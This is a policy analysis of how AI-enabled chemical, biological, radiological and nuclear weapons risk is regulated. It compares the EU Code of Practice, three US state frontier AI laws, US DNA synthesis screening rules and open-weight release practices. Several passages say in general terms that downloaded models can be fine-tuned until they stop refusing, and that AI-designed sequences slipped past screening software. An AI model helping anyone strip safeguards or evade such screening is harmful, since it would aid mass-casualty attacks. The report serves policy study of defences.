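The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to a model after its release, at no charge, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A company is exempt if its model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe. It generally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. UK AISI, by contrast, has access only as long as companies choose to give it.

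The Code is less clear about radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed it, but their published frameworks have no threshold for either kind of weapon. Because the Code groups all four kinds as a single risk, a company might argue that a tier for biology is enough. That would defeat much of the purpose of listing all four. The AI Office could settle this by asking for a separate tier for each kind.

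### Signatures and enforcement

By September 2026, more than 20 companies had signed the full Code, according to the European Commission. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the safety chapter applies only to the few companies that build the most advanced models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list.

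Meta refused to sign the Code because it thought the Code would restrict innovation, and it said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Act still applies to Meta, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that do not sign must show that they comply in some other way. For companies that do sign, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, so they can be more certain about what officials will check. However, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

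The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

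It is unclear how far the Commission has used these powers over weapons risk. Its first step would probably be to request information, and it does not have to announce such requests. A recall would do little about copies people had already downloaded. Still, the AI Act is the only one of the four laws that itself lets officials take a model off the market because of its dangers.

### One definition in three states

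Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to a single incident that causes either "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or property damage above $1 billion. The other two states later adopted this definition.

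The incident must also be of a listed type. In one type, a model gives someone "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a CBRN weapon. In the others, a model commits a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

A company may set a higher casualty threshold than the states do. xAI's framework of August 2025, for example, addressed events causing more than 100 deaths, whereas the state definition also covers an attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 30 more. The states' alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage matters most for radiological weapons, because a dirty bomb could contaminate a city centre at enormous cost without killing 50 people.

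The definition requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but does not specify how likely the harm must be. Two companies could agree that a model might contribute to 1,000 deaths but disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of this is material.

It also excludes information that people can easily get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion is better drafted than many company thresholds because a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival chatbot that gives the same help.

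A company could still argue that a model had only repeated public facts, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic argued about the transcripts published in April 2026. But the law refers to "assistance", which could include finding and organizing those facts for a novice. If a case reached court, the outcome might depend on whether the judge considered that work assistance or only information.

### What New York and Illinois changed

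New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage, with CBRN weapons among the listed causes.

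Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing to a version with weaker duties. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* halves the number of victims in the definition of catastrophic risk, to match California's, and drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The definition is now broader, but meeting it triggers only planning and disclosure duties.

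California had also considered limiting a company's decision to release a model, then dropped the idea. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as a weaker successor to SB 1047.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in the summer of 2026. It uses the 50-person definition, although a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, proposed a threshold of 100. The law firm Latham & Watkins confirms that the exclusions in the three state laws match.

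### Which companies, and what they must do

The state laws apply to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training. Most of the important duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The laws do not cover a company that only builds products on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

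These limits exclude biological design tools, which are not general-purpose and are far too small. The protein model ESM3 exceeded the limit for biology in Biden's order but falls far below the states' limit. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the updates are meant to keep the definitions focused on the most advanced general models.

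A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other subjects, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews all of this before a release. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while the other two states require only a description of how it "approaches" them.

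By the time it releases a model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. It may leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but must explain the omissions as far as it safely can. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

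| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027, framework and audits January 2028 |
| Computing limit | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Harm from CBRN weapons | No figure | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Same as California | Same as California |
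| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None | None | Annual audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The states' penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek these fines, and only from large developers. Smaller developers above the computing limit have some duties but don't face these fines for ignoring them.

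The ban on false statements may influence companies more than the fines do. All three states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company now has a legal reason to check that its biological filters cover every user before it says so in a system card. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent section.

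The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, to a new office in New York's financial regulator, and to the Illinois emergency management agency. These agencies know how to respond to disasters or supervise companies, but they will probably need outside help to judge whether a virology test was hard enough. The laws do not require a company to give the agencies its model, so the agencies will depend on the company's account of the results.

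### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Every year from 2028, a large developer must hire an outside firm with expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy.

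California considered the same requirement but left it out of the enacted law. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois's audits start two years earlier than California had planned, so its auditors may at first be short of people who understand both biology and AI.

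An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. Like the auditors in the White House accord, the auditor would not normally judge whether a filter is too weak or a threshold too high, because the law sets no standard for either. But Illinois can fine a company that does not hire an auditor.

### Forty deaths and $800 million

An example shows how much depends on the definitions. Suppose that in March 2028, when all four laws should be fully in force, a large developer's chatbot materially helps a novice release a toxic chemical. The release kills 40 people and causes $800 million in property damage. The developer sells the model in the EU and all three states.

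On these figures alone, the event does not meet the states' definition. The 40 deaths do not exceed 50, $800 million is less than $1 billion, and a developer does not have to add the two together. But chemical attacks usually injure more people than they kill. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack killed about a dozen people and injured more than a thousand. If the release in the example also seriously injured 11 people, the total of 51 would make the event large enough.

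The help would also have to be "expert-level". Material help to a novice can be much simpler, such as explaining a textbook or keeping a nervous beginner on course. The developer could therefore dispute that the definition was met, even if hundreds of people were hurt.

The EU sets no minimum number of deaths for CBRN risk. Signatories must always assess the risk of enabling a chemical attack, and a death linked to an AI system can count as a serious incident that the company must report.

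| | Does the event meet the definition? | What the developer had to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, as a CBRN risk | Assess the risk, set and justify a tier, apply safeguards, send the AI Office a Model Report |
| California | Only with at least 11 serious injuries and expert-level help | Publish and follow a framework, publish a summary of its risk assessments |
| New York | Same as California | The same, with a more detailed framework and a registration |
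| Illinois | Same as California | The same as California, with a registration and an annual audit |

The duties in the last column depend on the size of the company and the model, so the developer would have had them whatever the attack's outcome. The death toll mainly affects what happens afterwards. If the event does not meet the state definition, the developer may not have to report it as a "critical safety incident", although officials would badly want to know how the chatbot had helped.

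The figures also influence which dangers a company studies. A developer might give chemical attacks little space in its framework if it expects most of them to kill fewer than 50 people. That would be a mistake in both law and judgement, because the definition covers foreseeable risks and a chemical release can foreseeably hurt more than 50 people. An attorney general could question a framework that covered only pandemics.

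None of the four laws would have required the developer to get official permission before releasing the model. The New York and Illinois laws also do not give victims a right to sue over a violation. Victims could still sue under ordinary liability law, which the state laws leave in place.

### Holding a company to its own rules

The state laws leave companies almost entirely free to set the threshold. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and does not prescribe particular standards. In the EU, the company also sets the threshold, but it must persuade an office that can investigate and impose penalties.

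The laws make companies only partly accountable for keeping to their thresholds. Suppose a company's framework requires two separate filters on any model that passes a certain biology test. If the company releases such a model with only one filter ready, it has broken its framework, and each of the three states could fine it.

The company could instead rewrite the framework so that one filter is enough, and then release the model. In all three states, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The justification must not be misleading, but the laws do not require it to be good. Such changes can be large. Anthropic, for example, removed its general promise to pause and published its reasons.

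In the EU, a signatory that weakened its framework would have to send the AI Office the new version with a log of the changes, and would still have to show that the risks were acceptable. Officials could reject its reasoning, whereas in the states an attorney general can mainly ask whether the company followed its own rules.

The state laws may also encourage vague promises. A company can hardly break its word if it wrote "we may consider not releasing" instead of "we will not release". Many frameworks already used such vague language when researchers compared them in 2025, before any of these laws applied. New York's requirement for detail might help if the new office enforces it.

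Breaches are also hard to find. SB 53 was in force during the last months that Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractors' platforms. The company found no evidence of misuse, so the gap was probably not a critical safety incident that it had to report. The gap might still have broken the law if the company's framework had promised filters there. But California had no inspectors who could have found out, so the state would have depended on an employee's tip or the company's own disclosure.

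The laws still make it easier to compare companies and to notice when one lowers its standards. New York's legislators found that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that some provided too little information. A company without a framework must now write one, and a company that has one can no longer abandon it quietly.

### Critics from both directions

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 is too weak and that its enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The case of Anthropic's contractors supports this criticism, and Illinois's audits partly address it.

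Industry critics complain of the opposite. Meta objected to the EU Code, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports warnings that New York's law could slow innovation and split national policy. The worry about innovation is weak for the final state laws, because they apply in full only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which already published similar documents. It has more force in the EU, where a Model Report takes much more work and might delay a launch.

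The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weaker than it was. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York moved closer to California, and a company could probably satisfy all three states with one framework. Companies still have to track different deadlines, agencies and fees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that the three laws are becoming a national standard in practice.

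Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, said governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards instead of banning them, the Daily Herald reports. Comparing AI with these technologies is a fair argument for regulation, but it makes the Illinois law sound stronger than it is. Aviation authorities set safety standards and certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, whereas Illinois will check whether an AI company has followed its own safety rules.

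### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state AI laws, and Republicans have urged it to do so. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. He also asked for a bill that would replace conflicting state laws with a national policy.

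The executive order could not repeal state laws, and it did not stop states from enacting new ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following year. The order may still have helped companies that wanted weaker duties, because a governor who expects a lawsuit has reason to prefer a law that resembles one already in force elsewhere.

The states have also prepared for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. California and New York can let companies meet their duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole Act, but only if those rules also require independent audits.

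A single national law would be simpler for companies and could cover developers that the three states cannot easily reach. The federal government could also use classified knowledge and specialist testers that state agencies lack. But Congress might adopt the weakest version and forbid states to go further, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the model. If Congress did so before 2028, it would cancel Illinois's audits before they began.

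## Screening of DNA orders

The EU and state laws put duties on companies that build AI models. Another control depends on firms that make DNA to order, which need not have any connection to AI. Anyone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from these firms. Before shipping an order, a firm can screen it by checking what the customer has asked for and who the customer is. In November 2026 the US government made this screening compulsory for research it funds, though the policy takes full effect only in October 2027. Federal policy still leaves screening voluntary for privately funded buyers in the United States.

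### Two checks before shipping

A customer sends the supplier a sequence as a text file. Software compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins, looking for what officials call sequences of concern. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains from his experience at a DNA company that if the software finds one, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. US health department guidance, in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, also recommends that suppliers confirm that each recipient of a sequence of concern is legitimate and keep records of the transfer.

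Checking the customer matters because a match with a dangerous sequence is, by itself, weak evidence of bad intent. A vaccine developer may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and a supplier that knows its customer can fill the order. AI companies face the same problem with biologists' questions, but a chatbot usually has much less information about who is asking.

Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, complicate screening. No supplier sees the individual orders, so any check has to happen when the machine is sold or inside the machine.

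Industry built most of the system for screening DNA orders. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations responded by developing screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily, while the government mostly reacted to events. Many suppliers later joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol. Gammack calls this useful but "largely an honor system".

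Suppliers pay for screening, which also takes staff time, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale. A competitor that skips the checks therefore has lower costs and may win the customer. Suppliers can presumably raise their prices to cover some of the expense, but only if their rivals have it too. The public gets most of the benefit, which is a good reason for a rule that applies to every supplier, or for a subsidy. The screening software also needs constant updating. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that somebody must fund the updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them, and suggests that India could sell this upkeep cheaply to laboratories in poorer countries.

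### From a supplier's word to federal tests

The health department had already issued voluntary guidance for suppliers when the White House science office released a framework on 29 April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists had to agree, as a condition of federal life sciences funding, to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from suppliers that followed the framework. This needed no new law, because the government can attach conditions to its own grants.

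The weak point was that a supplier could declare its own compliance without proving it. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* does so in three sentences. The company may well have done everything it promised, but its statement was the only evidence a buyer had.

Parts of the framework took effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. He called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening in the order, which Rutgers University quotes in its advice to researchers. He repeated the aim in his AI Action Plan that July, but the deadline passed in August with no new policy.

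Suppliers then spent more than a year unsure what applied to them. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the Biden framework as scrapped. Yet Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned in early October that a stricter federal standard would begin on 13 October. It would require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Officials had not yet published the guidance they had promised on how to do this.

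The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the main terms. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA strand) with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

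The new policy divides the work differently from how it is divided for AI models. NIST maintains the list of worrying sequences, which is equivalent to a capability threshold, and tests both the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them. The policy prescribes the main safeguards. The supplier still decides whether to ship, but under rules that others wrote. In the United States, an AI company itself sets the capability threshold, tests the model, chooses the safeguards and decides whether to release the model.

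The penalties are also heavier than any in the state AI laws, at least for a university. An institution that commits a breach can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its law against fraud by people it pays.

Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report that relays news from *Science*, cites Drew Endy of Stanford, who saw real progress in the move from voluntary checks to verified ones. Kevin Esvelt, who had helped Casagrande with his test tubes, also welcomed the policy, but thought some of the wording vague and the minimum length of 50 too generous. He expected it to create a great deal of extra work for university biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins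 noted that the rules on benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use.

Funding may be the policy's most serious weakness. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the agency will get enough for so much work in so little time. NIST also houses the government's AI testing centre, whose budget is already small for its task. If NIST verifies the software late or tests it lightly, certification could mean little more than the old declarations did.

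### Where screening is compulsory

The federal policy covers only buyers who use public money, so a private company, a privately funded laboratory or an individual can still use a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Suppliers with both public and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but those with only private customers have little reason to start screening.

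| Place | What suppliers or buyers must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US, federally funded life sciences | Buy only from certified suppliers that screen | Compulsory: issued November 2026, full force October 2027 |
| US, everyone else | Nothing under the federal policy | Voluntary |
| Britain | Follow government guidance if they choose | Voluntary: guidance of October 2024 |
| European Union | Screen orders and check customers, under the Commission's proposed Biotech Act | Proposed December 2025, not binding as a proposal |

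Britain asked its suppliers and their customers to follow a voluntary common standard, while the European Commission proposed a legal duty, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to take effect. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers. This is plausible for firms that sell a lot to the United States, but the rules would not affect a foreign supplier that serves only its home market.

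Several bills in Congress would go further than the White House policy. The most comprehensive is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar supports. It would direct the commerce secretary to make DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and require a review of the government's scattered powers over biotechnology.

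Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece in favour of such laws, lists other bills. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would require screening and make federal agencies buy only from verified suppliers. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would have NIST develop technical standards, which would be useful but would not by themselves require anyone to screen. The Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, from one senator of each party, also sets screening requirements. California has considered its own bill, AB 1864. Gammack welcomes it as a start but thinks buyers could easily avoid it by ordering from another state.

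NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which opens in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A statute would last longer than the present policy, which a future president could replace as easily as Trump replaced Biden's.

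### A flaw repaired before publication

In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and partners published a study in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues). It found by computer simulation that AI-redesigned sequences could pass the screening software that suppliers used. The researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous in reality. How they handled the discovery is more relevant here, because no law specified what they should do with it.

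They had early results by October 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues took a paper to a workshop at the University of Washington. Greg McKelvey, then in charge of biosecurity at the White House's National Security Council, read it there and informally advised them not to distribute it, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. He did not order them to withhold it.

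Microsoft then brought in organisations that could fix the fault. Its *Paraphrase Project* page lists contributors from two large DNA suppliers, Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience, and from RTX BBN, a defence contractor's research arm that makes screening software. Others came from Aclid, the research organisation Battelle and IBBIS, a non-profit that promotes biosecurity. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that they worked in confidence for ten months and distributed a software patch to suppliers worldwide before publishing anything. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the patched software still missed a small fraction of the sequences.

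*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work, but Horvitz, quoted in The Tech, called replication by bad actors "the exact same thing we're trying to avoid". *Science* then published the paper with access to the sensitive data restricted. IBBIS, which received money from Microsoft, decides how much of the data each applicant may see, a system *Science* had never used before.

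Each party did the work it was equipped to do. Microsoft could find the flaw, the software makers could fix it, the suppliers could install the fix, and the official knew enough about the threat to urge silence. IBBIS, a non-profit with no product to sell, could keep the data for years, although it had also taken part in the study and so is not a complete outsider.

The arrangement worked because everyone involved cooperated voluntarily. Microsoft could have published at once or told nobody, and no general screening law required suppliers to install the patch. NIST's new tests could identify a supplier that hasn't installed it, if that supplier wants certification, but someone still has to discover and report the next flaw. NTI's account of the policy describes no requirement for AI developers to do so.

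### Materials before information

Some people conclude that governments should concentrate on this physical step and ask less of AI models, and ChinaTalk makes a version of this argument. A design made with a chatbot's help still has to become a physical thing, and DNA suppliers are among the few places where a check can stop that. Screening also works against customers who used a model that its developer cannot withdraw, or who learned everything from textbooks. Governments can verify screening more easily than a promise about a model. ChinaTalk also describes screening as a good subject for talks between the United States and China, because neither country has a strong reason to object and it places little burden on AI developers.

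In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the signatories warned that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from biological weapons, and called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive safeguards. There is some reason to be suspicious of the AI companies' recommendation, because another industry would pay for it. But FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from a think tank that helped to organise the letter, notes that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. Their support is more persuasive because they would bear the cost, although large suppliers that already screen would also gain from a rule that raised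 their rivals' expenses. Hopkins lists capture of the regulator by industry among the risks.

The main reply is that screening has too many gaps to be enough on its own. By ChinaTalk's count, about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, where American rules affect them only if they want American customers. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter organisms in many ways without ordering new DNA. She wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

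Even the supporters' targets leave room for failure. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that campaigns for screening. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied to the suppliers that screen, then

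0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of suppliers would catch a dangerous order. A customer who chose at random would probably be caught and, under the new American policy, might be reported to the FBI. A customer who knew which suppliers belonged to the other 28% would not be. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and public statements to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are lax. A law that covered every supplier would reduce the dependence on such uncertainty.

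The case for controlling materials also varies with the weapon. It is strongest for nuclear weapons and fairly strong for radiological ones, because governments already control the materials for both. DNA screening provides a partial equivalent for biological weapons but does not address chemical ones. Many chemical weapon ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, so a check strict enough to stop a poisoner could burden thousands of legitimate buyers. If governments required fewer safeguards on AI models because DNA suppliers were screening orders, they would reduce protection against chemical attacks without replacing it.

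For biology, one capable AI model could weaken both the chatbot's filter and the DNA supplier's screening, so the second may not stop a person who gets past the first. Monrad and colleagues warn that many current screening methods may be inadequate without further repairs because of what AI agents can now do, and they are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it becomes less robust than they had hoped. NTI wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Software that passed could still fail against a later model, so a government that relied mainly on DNA suppliers would still need to know what new AI models can do, preferably before their release.

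## Models that anyone can download

Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, alter them and keep the old version indefinitely. The developer therefore has to put any safeguard it wants to rely on in place before release. It cannot fix a flaw later in the way that DNA suppliers can patch their screening software or Anthropic can retrain a filter that lets too much through.

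### What a developer gives up

People who use Claude or ChatGPT send their questions to the company's computers. The company can read the questions, run a filter alongside the model and close the accounts of people who misuse it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that this oversight helped Anthropic find and ban users whose requests could have supported biological weapons work.

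Developers cannot see how people use a downloaded model, and they have no accounts to close. The filter is a separate program, so it does not come with the weights. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but users can alter the weights until it stops refusing. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found that their abilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. She adds that getting information out of a model is only a small step towards an attack.

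The size of the best models limits who can run them. Hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, has 770 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). At one byte each, the parameters would need six Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Most individuals would have to rent such machines from a cloud company, which can refuse a customer but does not normally inspect what customers ask their own models. Developers also publish smaller models that run on a good home computer.

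A developer can still limit the danger before release by keeping harmful material out of the training data, or by testing how much harm the most dangerous users could do with the model. If neither step gives it enough confidence that release is safe, it can keep the weights private.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in more than five years. OpenAI's researchers assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards, so they trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even these versions did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level.

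According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger of the two models did not reach the High capability level. The testers had used OpenAI's own training technology, which few attackers could match. OpenAI also examined whether the release would add much to what people could already download, and found that another open model scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological abilities of open models.

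This test is much more informative than checking whether the published model refuses, because it measures what the model can do once its refusals are removed. Its conclusion may not last, because training methods improve and in a few years someone could get more out of the same weights than OpenAI could in 2025. As other open models become more capable, a more dangerous model can still compare well with them. OpenAI's fixed "High" level guards against this as long as the company keeps it.

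OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a High model, but users can remove the safeguards from an open model. OpenAI therefore probably could not publish the weights of a High model without breaking or rewriting the framework. It released GPT-5 in the same week as gpt-oss but, unlike gpt-oss, treated it as High and did not publish its weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

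Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. Data filtering removes certain texts before training begins, to try to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested this on language models whose training data contained no documents on dual-use biology. Their general abilities did not suffer, and they scored poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The scores stayed low even after researchers trained the models on up to 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million words) of the kind of text that had been left out.

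Later studies had similar results. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford, among others, in which data filtering resisted tampering better than other safeguards and took orders of magnitude more computing to undo.

There are three reasons for caution. First, the models in *Deep Ignorance* had about seven billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Hy4. Second, they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so a filtered model may still be a good tutor for a novice who has found the facts elsewhere. Third, the research concerned biology, and a filter for chemical weapons might be harder to design because much of the relevant chemistry is ordinary industrial knowledge.

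Filtering also takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers, and no user-verification scheme can restore it. Another training technique could produce two versions of a model, one with the dual-use ability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. Guerra doubts that safeguards will ever fully resist tampering, but points out that people get around the safeguards on closed models too.

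### How far Chinese models trail

By 2026 many of the most capable open-weight models came from China. Government testers do not need an agreement with the developers of these models, because they can download the weights like anyone else. The US testing centre, then called CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 this way after the Beijing company Z.ai released it on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025. CAISI had previously put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

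OpenAI treated its flagship models of late 2025 as High in biology. If GLM-5.2 matches them in biology as it does overall, anyone can now download, without a filter, a model as capable in biology as those OpenAI thought needed one. CAISI did not directly test whether it does, but its results suggest that the gap is narrower in science than in hacking.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
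|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
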